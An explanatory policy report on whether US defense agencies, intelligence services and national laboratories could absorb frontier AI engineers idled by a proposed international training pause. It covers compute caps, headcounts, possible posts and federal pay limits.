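# Defense and intelligence agencies as employers of idled AI engineers

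## Who would a training pause leave idle, and why would defense agencies want them?

A training pause is an agreed halt to training artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set size, while existing models stay in use. During training, a developer feeds a model huge quantities of text and other data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well. The largest training runs use thousands of specialized chips and produce the most capable systems, known as frontier models. A pause would forbid the main work of the small number of researchers and engineers who know how to design, run and debug training at this scale.

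Defense ministries, intelligence services and national laboratories (government-owned research centers, such as those that design American nuclear weapons) are obvious employers for these people, and a government might have its own reasons to want them there. Such hiring, or absorption, could help a pause or undo it, because engineers who can recognize a forbidden training run can also start one.

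### What a pause would forbid

No pause is in force anywhere, so the best way to see what one would do is to look at a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a complete one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that wants to stop the development of AI far smarter than humans until someone knows how to build it safely.

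Their main tool is a compute cap, which limits the total computation one training run may use. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Before a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer must open its code and data to an international technical body, and on-site inspectors from the United States and China must approve the run in writing. Runs below 10²² need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ covers post-training, the further training of an existing model. Without it, companies could keep improving the models they had at signing.

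These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the cap, and any frontier training run today would exceed it. Small users would hardly notice. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, together costing about $500,000 in 2025, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at realistic efficiency. They would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

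A cap on computation alone would not keep capability from rising, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The amount needed has historically fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, after two years of unrestricted research, a run at the cap could match one that would have needed nine times as much computation at the start. The draft therefore also forbids research that makes general-purpose training substantially better or more efficient, methods for spreading a run over scattered chips that inspectors cannot see, and the design of more efficient AI chips.

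This research ban may matter more for employment than the cap. According to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments that used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Much of the research staff could therefore keep working under a cap alone.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist. The closest moves toward it in 2026 fell well short. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), they asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown but did not ask for a slowdown now. On November 30 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a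 "Manchester Compact" for the G20 countries on human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), contains no limit on training. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejects a pause outright. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

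### Which jobs would stop

The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" is a fair guide to who would be idle. It covers model architectures, the curation and generation of training data, training algorithms, and parallelism strategies (ways of splitting one training run over many chips). It excludes anything that does not change a model's parameters, such as prompting. By this definition, an AI company's staff would divide roughly as follows.

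| Work | Under the draft agreement |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, the first and largest run that creates a model | Stops for every frontier model |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other post-training | Stops above 10²³ FLOP; needs approval from 10²² |
| Research on training methods and training data | Stops where it would advance general-purpose models |
| Infrastructure for very large runs | Loses its purpose |
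| Serving existing models to customers | Continues on monitored chips |
| Products and tools for particular fields, such as medicine | Continues |
| Safety evaluations and the study of existing models | Mostly continues |

It is not always clear whose work the pause would stop. Running a finished model for users is legal, but Scher and colleagues also want to stop advances in the algorithms for running models, so an engineer who finds a much more efficient way to serve a chatbot could break the rules. Safety researchers who only test or inspect existing models could continue. Those who need to train large models for their experiments would need an exemption, which the draft allows for safety evaluations but does not guarantee. Designers of AI chips would also lose work, though they are a different profession.

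A ban on someone's work doesn't necessarily put them out of a job. Scher expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to be able to keep serving their existing models, and a company with paying customers can move a pretraining engineer to serving or products. Some engineers would accept such a move, so government recruiters would be competing with their current employers.

### How many people that is

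Estimates of the number of people who matter range from under 150 to tens of millions, mostly because they count different groups.

The smallest estimate comes from David Luan, who headed Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence when he gave it in 2025. Scher and colleagues report that Luan put the number of people who could be handed the enormous computing budget for a frontier model at "sub-150". His figure is a judgment about who could lead such a project, so it leaves out the other people a project needs. Scher and colleagues think the group critical to frontier development numbers in the hundreds.

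Their next figure, about 5,000, is for the technical staff of the top AI companies. They added up the contributors named in the technical reports and announcements of six developers: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3 and 544 for three Chinese models. They then nearly doubled the total of 2,708 to allow for companies, including Anthropic and xAI, that publish too little to count. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, around a million work for the relevant hardware companies, and tens of millions have some basic technical knowledge of AI. In the later paper, Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier development, which is a suitable range for deciding whom inspectors should monitor.

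The figure of 5,000 is too large for estimating how many people agencies could absorb, because contributor lists include staff whose work would continue during a pause. A few thousand worldwide seems a reasonable guess for those whose main work a pause would forbid, though the lists date from 2024 and 2025 and the companies have changed since. A fifth of the names belong to Chinese developers, and American agencies would not hire those people. That leaves perhaps one or two thousand engineers for the United States and its allies, including a few hundred at most whose whereabouts would really matter to a rival.

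### How much of the work still needs people

All these headcounts are based on the assumption that humans do the research, which is less true every month. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code added to its codebase. AI is also taking on other parts of research. The AI Security Institute (2026), the British government body that tests advanced models, sent the prime minister a letter about this on November 29. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives the letter's main figures. AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding stock.

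The evaluation organization METR assessed Anthropic's research in October. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, told a parliamentary committee that, according to the assessment, the company's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research and development, with substantial uncertainty.

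People still led, or at least shared the lead in, about three quarters of the work at one leading company in August. But the share led by AI had grown from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, so the August figure is a poor basis for planning. Scher expects AI to be doing a substantial part of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. These figures don't measure the skill Luan had in mind, the judgment to commit a vast budget to one training run, which might be the last part of the work that AI takes over.

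Automation can either raise or lower an idled engineer's value to a government. Existing models keep running under a pause, so a small team with good research agents and enough chips could do what used to take a large one, making each engineer more valuable. But Scher thinks that once models are capable enough at AI research, a secret project needs only computing power. Hiring the engineers would then offer very little protection.

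### Why a government might hire them

The oldest motive is to keep experts from working for someone else. Scher and colleagues point to the Alsos Mission, which sought out German nuclear scientists at the end of the Second World War partly to keep the Soviet Union from getting them. Under a pause, agencies would worry that a state outside the agreement, or a secret project inside it, could pay idled engineers to work for it. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. For a technical staff of 5,000, that would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people. Luan's figure of 150 people falls within that range, so the remaining effort could be dangerous if it involved the right people.

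But this motive is a reason to give the engineers good work of some kind, and hardly a reason to give them defense jobs in particular. A position at their old company would do, as would a funded civilian placement like those Western governments arranged for Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s.

Defense agencies have a stronger claim to these engineers if the aim is to be able to resume training. Breakout is a fast return to forbidden training by a state that leaves or breaks the agreement, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it could happen uncomfortably quickly under their draft, because the chips would still exist. A state's speed would then depend on whether it still had people who knew how to use them. A government that distrusts its rivals would want a team in reserve, and nothing in the draft forbids employing people who *could* do banned research so long as they don't. Its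 rivals would see the team too, and could conclude that the government was preparing for breakout. The team would also become less useful the longer the pause lasted. Scher and colleagues have decades in mind, and a pretraining team that had not trained a large model for fifteen years would be of limited help in restarting.

Defense agencies also need AI engineers for ordinary work, and that demand already exists with or without a pause. The British government's latest budget put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million, according to the Prime Minister's Office. If no new frontier models could be trained, a military would improve its AI mainly by getting more out of existing ones, and the people who built those models know their weaknesses. The fit is imperfect, because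 keeping a training run going on thousands of chips is a different skill from adapting a finished model to intelligence analysis. Under the draft, any further training above 10²² FLOP would also need approval from American and Chinese inspectors with supervised access to the code and the data. An agency that wanted to train on secret material would have to stay below that limit or negotiate an exemption.

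The last motive most directly serves the agreement, which needs people to check that others are keeping it. Inspectors would have to read training code and decide whether it contains a method not on the list of approved techniques. Auditors would work inside former AI companies. Interviewers would have to notice when a researcher's account of the past year made no technical sense. These jobs probably require experience training large models, and states would need such people early, since the draft gives them 120 days to locate their larger chip clusters and bring them into declared facilities.

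Monitoring declared organizations would probably take only a modest number of people. Scher thinks the best method would be automated review of code and chip use, with humans called in when something looks wrong. His precedent for resident auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two inspectors at each commercial power plant, by Scher and colleagues' count. The draft relies on each country's own intelligence services to find undeclared data centers and the people working in them, and those services would need staff who can recognize a secret training effort from the outside.

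## Which agencies could hire them, and for what work?

An idled AI engineer could become a US federal civil servant, work for a company or university that runs a laboratory for the government, or stay at an AI company that the government pays. The choice determines which pay rules apply, whether a foreigner is eligible, and how close the engineer would be to a computer large enough for forbidden training.

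### The military

The Army, Navy and Air Force departments and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office hire civilians as employees of the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. No reliable public count of their AI specialists exists, and the agencies themselves may not have one. Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski (2025), in *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series*, report one participant's estimate that 20% of the government's AI talent goes unidentified. The civilian workforce as a whole shrank by 10.7% between December 2024 and January 2026, according to Government Accountability Office figures in *Pentagon campaign seeks engineers for defense AI and software modernization*.

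The Pentagon mostly buys models and adapts them. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It owns supercomputers and rents cloud capacity from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but there is no public evidence that it trains frontier models on either. On its careers page, *Build with us*, the Department of War's AI office asks for "builders who care about shipped capability, not policy decks".

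The services' newest demand is for people who work on robots. The Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone programs under one headquarters, an Autonomous Warfare Command, by October 2027. The project's leaders were also due to give the services directions on robotics career fields by December 4, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Drones need small models that run on cheap, low-power chips. Some idled engineers could learn to build these models, though they don't do that work now.

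### The intelligence agencies

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes, is part of the Defense Department. The Central Intelligence Agency is independent and hires under its own rules. Both keep their AI headcounts and computers secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they train large models. They do use commercial models. In 2024, Microsoft set up a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a network cut off from the internet.

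The NSA probably has the most room to hire them. Tens of thousands of military personnel, civilians and contractors work at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). VandeHei, a reporter, calls it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the top models (attack them to find their weaknesses). That seems too strong, since a civilian body does similar tests, but the agency's role is clearly growing. VandeHei reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally delays them.

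### The national laboratories and research centers

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have the most powerful publicly known government computers and train their own AI models. Contractors run 16 of the 17. A physicist at Lawrence Livermore, which designs nuclear weapons, works for a company called Lawrence Livermore National Security, and one at Argonne, near Chicago, works for a company owned by the University of Chicago.

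In November 2025 President Trump signed an order starting the Genesis Mission. It directs the Energy Department to link the laboratories' supercomputers and data into one platform, train scientific models on it and build AI agents that do research. The department counts about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff across the laboratories. Probably very few of them have trained a large language model, though in 2023 a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tested methods for training a trillion-parameter model on its Frontier supercomputer, without completing the training.

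The laboratories' hardware is more than enough to break a compute cap. In October 2025 the Energy Department, Nvidia and Oracle announced two machines for Argonne, Equinox with 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and Solstice with 100,000. Even if each chip did only about 10¹⁵ operations per second, like the older H100s in Scher and colleagues' example, Equinox would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day, and Solstice in under three hours. An idled engineer hired by such a laboratory would have both the skill and the machine for forbidden training. That makes the laboratories the most natural employers for pretraining staff, and also the ones most likely to worry other countries.

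Federally funded research and development centers work for an agency under a long-term contract. Most of the national laboratories are such centers, as are the nonprofit MITRE, the MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of the RAND Corporation. Their staff aren't civil servants, and their computers are much smaller. Lincoln Laboratory's newest AI machine, presented in 2025, has about 600 Nvidia chips and would take about three weeks to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by the same calculation. The center that works on code-breaking belongs to the Institute for Defense Analyses, whose mathematicians work for the NSA.

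### The civilian testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models, often before their release, under voluntary agreements with AI companies. It does not build models. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and its staff are federal employees. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the old name remains common. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit includes unclassified tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and assessments of foreign models.

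CAISI is very small. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million and estimated that a full-sized center would need 184 staff and $84 million a year. IFP assumed that each post costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, then added margins for support, contracts and computing. At the same rates, $15 million pays for about 33 people, and the $27 million in the president's latest budget request would pay for about 59. Even a full-sized center would spend less than $6 million a year on computing, which at 2025 prices buys fewer than 200 H100s.

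The center is not recruiting. On September 30, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed all six teams as "not hiring at this time". The center's standing in Washington is also uncertain, which might make an engineer hesitate to start a second career there. In June, Senator Budd wrote to the White House about reports that someone had ordered the center to stop publishing its test results. His *CAISI Letter* (2026) also cites a June 2 executive order that gave AI security tasks to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A month later, the center still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

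### What the agencies advertise

The clearest public evidence of what the military wants is War Force, a campaign that the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) and the Pentagon ran in the summer of 2026 to recruit "forward deployed engineers". These engineers work beside a system's users and fit software to their needs. OPM's announcement, *War Force to Recruit Top Engineers to Enhance American Military Technological Dominance*, lists frontier AI among the technologies that recruits would deploy and integrate.

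The job notice on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, has the same emphasis. OPM required three technical skills: general programming and algorithms, turning requirements into working software, and debugging. The sample duties include integrating software into secure systems and modernizing the automated pipelines that teams use to test and release code. Experience deploying AI models counts toward the job, but neither the duties nor the requirements mention training them. Appointments last two years and can be extended to four, and other agencies can hire from the same list of candidates.

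Most frontier training staff could do this work, but it would use few of their rare skills. Infrastructure engineers would fit best, because their job is finding faults in large distributed systems. Post-training specialists would be useful wherever an agency wants to change how a model behaves. Pretraining researchers are experts in choosing the data, architecture and learning rates for runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and they would be starting over as good general programmers.

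The mismatch can persist even when an agency sets out to hire a specialist. Hague and colleagues report that agencies often steer people hired to build advanced AI tools into general information technology work, partly because managers hire them to "do AI" without a defined project. One participant advised agencies to be ready to recruit during mass layoffs in the technology industry. A training pause could create that opportunity, but only agencies with projects already prepared could make much use of it.

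CAISI's earlier notice for its Frontier Assessment team is a far better match. The duties listed on USAJOBS include running machine-learning experiments, tracking AI progress and building evaluation software, and applicants need experience in technical AI research or in building software systems. NIST issued the notice under a special authority for occupations with a "severe shortage of candidates". CAISI offers the best-fitting work, but it has room for a few dozen people and had no vacancies at the last update.

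### Four kinds of work a pause would permit

**Evaluating models** suits engineers who have trained models, because they are good at finding abilities that a simple test misses. The amount of work is harder to predict. With no new frontier models, the rush to test each one before release would stop, but users would still discover unexpected abilities in existing models as they found better ways to run them, and foreign models would need checking. Growing CAISI to IFP's full size would create about 150 posts, including some for managers and support staff. The NSA and the laboratories might add a few dozen more.

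**Cybersecurity and cryptography** matter most to the NSA. Few idled engineers are cryptographers, but recent discoveries came from powerful general models working on mathematics, and the people who trained those models know how to get better results from them. A group that worked only on code-breaking might need 50 people. Defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in government software, could employ many more, though ordinary security engineers with good AI tools could do much of it. The NSA is large enough that it could probably find room for 300 people if it wanted them.

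**Adapting existing models on classified networks** is the work most in demand now. Pentagon recruiters wanted hundreds of highly qualified applicants through War Force, which suggests that the departments could fill a few hundred posts. The draft treaty would still allow much of this work. Training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 100 billion active parameters could therefore learn from about 17 billion tokens before reaching 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft requires foreign inspectors' approval. That is about 12 billion words, enough for a large collection of intelligence reports. The limit would mainly affect agencies that wanted long reinforcement learning runs to teach a model new skills.

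Hardly any jobs in **verifying the agreement** exist yet. In a later report on the automation of AI research, IFP recommends that CAISI and the industry lead a consortium to develop verification technology. The consortium would have a data center that outsiders could fully check and sites for testing hardware. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to hire private AI specialists on contract to help interpret what they collect about foreign developers. If a treaty adopted the American nuclear regulator's practice of two resident inspectors per site, a hundred declared data centers would need 200 inspectors, some of whom would work for an international body. Verification would also require intelligence analysts and people to design the tools.

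The resulting ranges are rough, and they assume a government willing to pay for posts that mostly don't exist.

| Work | Likely US employers | Possible posts | Fit with training skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | CAISI, NSA, national laboratories | 100–250 | Good |
| Cybersecurity and cryptography | NSA and its research centers | 50–300 | Partial |
| Adapting models on classified networks | Military departments, Pentagon AI office, laboratories | 200–500 | Good for post-training and infrastructure, poor for pretraining |
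| Verifying the agreement | Intelligence agencies, CAISI, a new inspectorate | 100–300 | Good |

The total is 450 to 1,350 posts, compared with perhaps one or two thousand idled engineers in the United States and its allies. A determined American government could therefore employ a large share of them, and probably all of the few hundred who would matter most to a rival. The agencies currently have far fewer vacancies than this would require.

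### Paying companies to keep their people

The government could avoid most of these difficulties by leaving the engineers at their current companies. It would contract with an AI company for work that the pause permits, such as safety research, security or adapting models for government use, and the company would keep paying its staff. The national laboratories already have a similar arrangement, in which the government pays a contractor that employs the scientists.

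A contract avoids the federal salary ceiling, the federal hiring process and the two-year terms of programs like War Force, and engineers don't have to move to Washington. A contract can also cover foreigners if the work is unclassified, whereas CAISI employs only US citizens. Classified work would still require a security clearance. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also lists guest researcher positions, a looser arrangement, alongside federal jobs.

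IFP proposes something close to this. It suggests that CAISI contract directly with frontier companies for research on controlling and monitoring models, including subsidies for their computing. It also wants CAISI to write guidelines for an emergency in which AI capabilities grow very fast, including plans to move researchers and computing to safer work while keeping the companies commercially viable. IFP envisions a targeted slowdown of automated AI research, which is milder than a full training pause but raises much the same staffing problem.

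One objection to a contract is cost. A thousand engineers would cost $350 million a year at IFP's figure for a government post, and AI companies pay far more than the government does. A contract would also keep whole teams together, near the company's chips and model files. That would make breakout easier, so other countries would have less reason to trust the arrangement. A contract is also a poor fit for verification work, because an inspector on a company's payroll can't credibly inspect that company.

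### The cryptography request

In 2026 the NSA tried a version of this on one subject. It restricted what AI companies' researchers could do but did not hire them. While testing unreleased models, the researchers had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

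The request became public on December 3, when The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The pauses had started earlier. Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google had halted its cryptography research in November, and one said Anthropic had been holding off since October. OpenAI had paused too, according to the Reuters story, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. VandeHei wrote the same weekend that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

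The companies' public response doesn't settle that question. In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced no pause. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were adding safeguards to stop those models from helping to develop new attacks. They defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating on a podcast the next day, saying the government was right to decide how such sensitive work is done.

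The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to Reuters' sources. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Companies would also limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The US government often requires clearances for private employees who do sensitive work for it, but it has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

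If the NSA adopts the clearance rule, a company's researchers would need the government's permission to keep doing their jobs. The agency would gain much of an employer's control over them without paying their salaries, so it would have less reason to hire them.

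## Would the engineers accept the pay and the work?

Federal law limits what an agency can offer an idled engineer. At current pay levels the offer looks hopeless, because the top of the ordinary federal pay scale is less than a sixth of what Anthropic spends on its average employee. A training pause would narrow that gap, possibly by a lot. It would do less to settle whether people who chose to build chatbots want to work for a military or a spy agency.

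### How the General Schedule sets pay

Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, which has 15 grades with ten steps in each. The grade depends on the difficulty of the job, and the step rises with years of satisfactory service. Employees also receive a locality payment, a percentage of base pay that is higher where private employers pay more. By law, the total can't exceed the salary at level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior political appointees. *January 2026 Pay Adjustments* (Kupor, 2025), a memo by Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, lists that ceiling as $197,200 for 2026.

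In Washington, grade 13 starts at $121,785 and grade 14 at $143,913, according to OPM's pay table. *You can make up to $200K working in Trump's new 'Tech Force'* (Smith, 2025) reports that these are the usual grades for Tech Force, a federal program of two-year technology jobs advertised at $150,000 to $200,000. Grade 15, the highest, starts at $169,279 and reaches the pay cap at step 6, so its last five steps pay the same. Someone who began at step 1 would normally need seven years to reach the cap, though agencies can start well-qualified people at a higher step.

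Moving the job to California hardly helps. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-SF* lists a locality payment of 46.34% for the San Francisco area, and at that rate grade 15 reaches the same ceiling at step 3. An agency with an office near the AI companies still couldn't pay its best engineers more than it pays in Washington.

Bonuses add a little, but most employees' total pay for 2026, including bonuses, can't exceed $253,100. Senior executives and senior technical staff can receive up to $292,300, the vice president's salary, if their agency has a certified appraisal system.

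### Ways above the ceiling

Congress has created several exceptions. The more generous ones cover few people.

| Route | Highest pay in 2026 | Number of posts |
|---|---|---|
| General Schedule | $197,200 | No fixed limit |
| Senior technical and scientific posts | $228,000 | Limited by each agency's allocation |
| Energy Department's special authority | $228,000 | 60 |
| NSA cyber experts, certified by name | $292,300 | 100 |
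| Military laboratories | $379,650, or more if the service secretary approves | 15 |
| DARPA and four other defense offices | $438,450 | 250 |
| Contractor-run national laboratories | Set by the contractor | No fixed limit |

The 250 posts come from *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science*, a section of the U.S. Code of federal laws. It lets five defense offices pay up to 150% of the vice president's salary, for four-year terms that can be extended by up to two years. DARPA, which funds high-risk military research, has 140 of the posts. It uses the authority largely for program managers, who choose and fund other people's research, so many of those posts are already filled. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, has 35. Another 30 are for finance experts, which leaves 220 for scientists and engineers, including the posts already filled.

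The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, an obvious employer for an idled engineer, isn't one of the five offices. It had authority to fill five expert posts at no more than the ordinary senior technical rate, but that authority expired at the end of 2024, and the U.S. Code still showed that date in June 2026. An older authority, the U.S. Code's *Attracting highly qualified experts*, covers the whole department but limits basic pay to the senior technical maximum plus locality pay.

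The military laboratories have the only federal hiring route with no fixed limit on pay. The U.S. Code lets them pay up to 150% of the top Executive Schedule rate, and more with the approval of the Army, Navy or Air Force secretary. But each military department may have only five such posts at a time, for terms under five years. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* lets the Energy Department's science chief fill 60 posts outside civil service rules, but these pay much less. They are also in the department itself, not in the laboratories its contractors run.

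Intelligence agencies have their own technical pay scale, which helps junior staff more than senior ones. Under the U.S. Code, an agency may raise pay for science and technology jobs by up to 30% over the normal maximum, for up to 50 people or 5% of its posts, whichever is greater. The raised pay cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, which already caps the General Schedule, so a young engineer could start near the cap but an experienced one would gain nothing.

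The NSA has extra authority to pay up to $228,000 for jobs in its cyber mission, and up to $292,300, bonuses included, for as many as 100 people whom its director certifies by name to the defense secretary. An engineer who used AI to find flaws in encryption would plausibly qualify, but one who adapted chatbots for intelligence analysts might not. Agencies report their use of these rates to the congressional intelligence committees, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 100 places are free.

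Contractor-run national laboratories are not bound by federal pay scales, but the government limits how much of any one contractor employee's pay it will reimburse. The limit was $671,000 in 2025, and agency heads can make narrow exceptions for scientists and engineers whose skills they need. The laboratories pay ordinary researchers far less. They tend to advertise jobs for machine-learning scientists at about $150,000 to $250,000, close to federal rates. A laboratory director could legally offer an idled engineer $600,000, but would then have to justify that salary to weapons physicists who earn much less.

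In a strategy memo issued on January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered the whole department to use its special hiring and pay authorities for AI jobs (Department of War, 2026). The memo gave each part of the department 60 days to produce an AI hiring plan. Hegseth can make managers use the existing posts, but only Congress can create more.

Congress has raised pay limits quickly when it wanted to. Until December 2024, only ten posts under the expert-hiring law, five at DARPA and five at the Space Development Agency, could pay 150% of the top Executive Schedule rate. A single defense act then raised the maximum and extended it to all 250 posts. Another 500 posts at $438,450 would cost about $219 million a year, roughly the maximum value of one of the Pentagon's 2025 contracts with an AI company. Winning political support might be harder than covering the cost, since each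 of those engineers could earn more than the president, whose salary is $400,000.

### What the engineers earn now

The best public figures for 2026 come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. The company spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, or $106,920 per employee per month, which is about $1.28 million over a year (Kabir, 2026, *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*).

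Most of Anthropic's spending on staff is stock-based pay, which came to $1.07 billion for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports Negative 3% GAAP Margin After Stock Compensation and Related Expenses* (2026). The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The yearly average per employee is therefore about $808,000 in shares and $475,000 in everything else, which 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, lists as wages, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes.

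This average probably understates what frontier training staff get, because it includes recruiters, lawyers and salespeople. It also counts shares at their accounting cost, which normally depends on their value when granted, so anyone who received shares before a big rise in the company's value has done much better. OpenAI seems to pay even more. The Wall Street Journal calculated in late 2025 that its stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth over $1 billion, and who left after a year. The "sub-150" people whom Luan would trust with a frontier computing budget are bargaining in that market, and no government pay scale comes close to it.

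A more typical engineer might earn $400,000 a year in salary and bonus and $800,000 in shares, which is close to Anthropic's average after excluding benefits and payroll taxes. The whole package is 6.1 times the General Schedule ceiling, but the cash part is only twice the ceiling. A DARPA post at $438,450 would raise the engineer's cash income. The engineer would lose only the shares, which are the part of the package most exposed to a pause.

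### What a pause would do to the comparison

Investors value AI companies mainly for their expected growth. Kabir reports that Anthropic could be worth $1.5 trillion when it goes public. The company took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, so that valuation would be about 22 times its annualized revenue. If investors would pay only five times revenue after a pause, and revenue stayed the same, the shares would lose 77% of their value.

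The fall in the value of their shares could be much smaller. A pause would stop every competitor from releasing a better model, so the companies with the best models would keep their lead longer and could spend less on training. Either way, staff might be unable to sell their shares quickly. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's shares had no public market before the planned offering.

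Once nobody will pay the old package, the agency only has to beat the best offer the engineer can still get. That offer might come from the engineer's current employer, another software company, a trading firm or a drug developer. These employers could be selective, since a thousand or more people with similar skills would be looking for work at once. Ordinary programming is also a less reliable fallback than it used to be, now that AI writes so much code.

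The table below reworks the example for the same engineer, using assumed private offers to show how much depends on the rest of the job market.

| Best private offer still open | Yearly value | Compared with $197,200 (General Schedule) | Compared with $292,300 (NSA experts) | Compared with $438,450 (DARPA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a pause: the present job | $1,200,000 | 6.1 times | 4.1 times | 2.7 times |
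| Move to products at the same company; shares lose half their value | $800,000 | 4.1 times | 2.7 times | 1.8 times |
| A job at another technology or finance company | $500,000 | 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.1 times |
| A weak market, with AI companies cutting staff | $300,000 | 1.5 times | 1.0 times | 0.7 times |

In the two middle cases, General Schedule pay is still far from competitive. The NSA's expert rate becomes competitive only in a weak market, and DARPA's does so somewhat sooner. But the federal routes that pay $292,300 or more have only 335 places for scientists and engineers, many of them occupied, while the work a pause would permit might need 450 to 1,350 people. Unless Congress acted or the laboratories used their freedom to set higher salaries, most offers would be for $228,000 or less. The contract route, which leaves engineers at their companies, avoids most of this problem.

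In the first months of the pause, nobody would know whether it would last. An engineer with unvested shares in an AI company would have good reason to stay, because those shares could quickly regain their value if the agreement collapsed. Government recruiters would probably do better in the second year than in the first, but inspectors would have to start work within months.

Some engineers could afford to ignore the pay. A person who sold a few million dollars' worth of shares before the pause can take a government salary for a few years or stop working altogether. The offer that worries security officials most, from a secret project or a state outside the agreement, could exceed anything in the table. Raising federal salaries by $100,000 wouldn't outbid it. Keeping engineers from accepting such an offer would have to depend mostly on criminal penalties and their own scruples.

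### Shares as a conflict of interest

Shares that an engineer keeps may cause more trouble than shares that lose value. Federal employees generally can't take pay from an outside employer for their government work, or act officially in matters where they have a financial stake. AI companies usually hand over shares in installments over several years, so an engineer who leaves for government may forfeit some or remain tied to the company.

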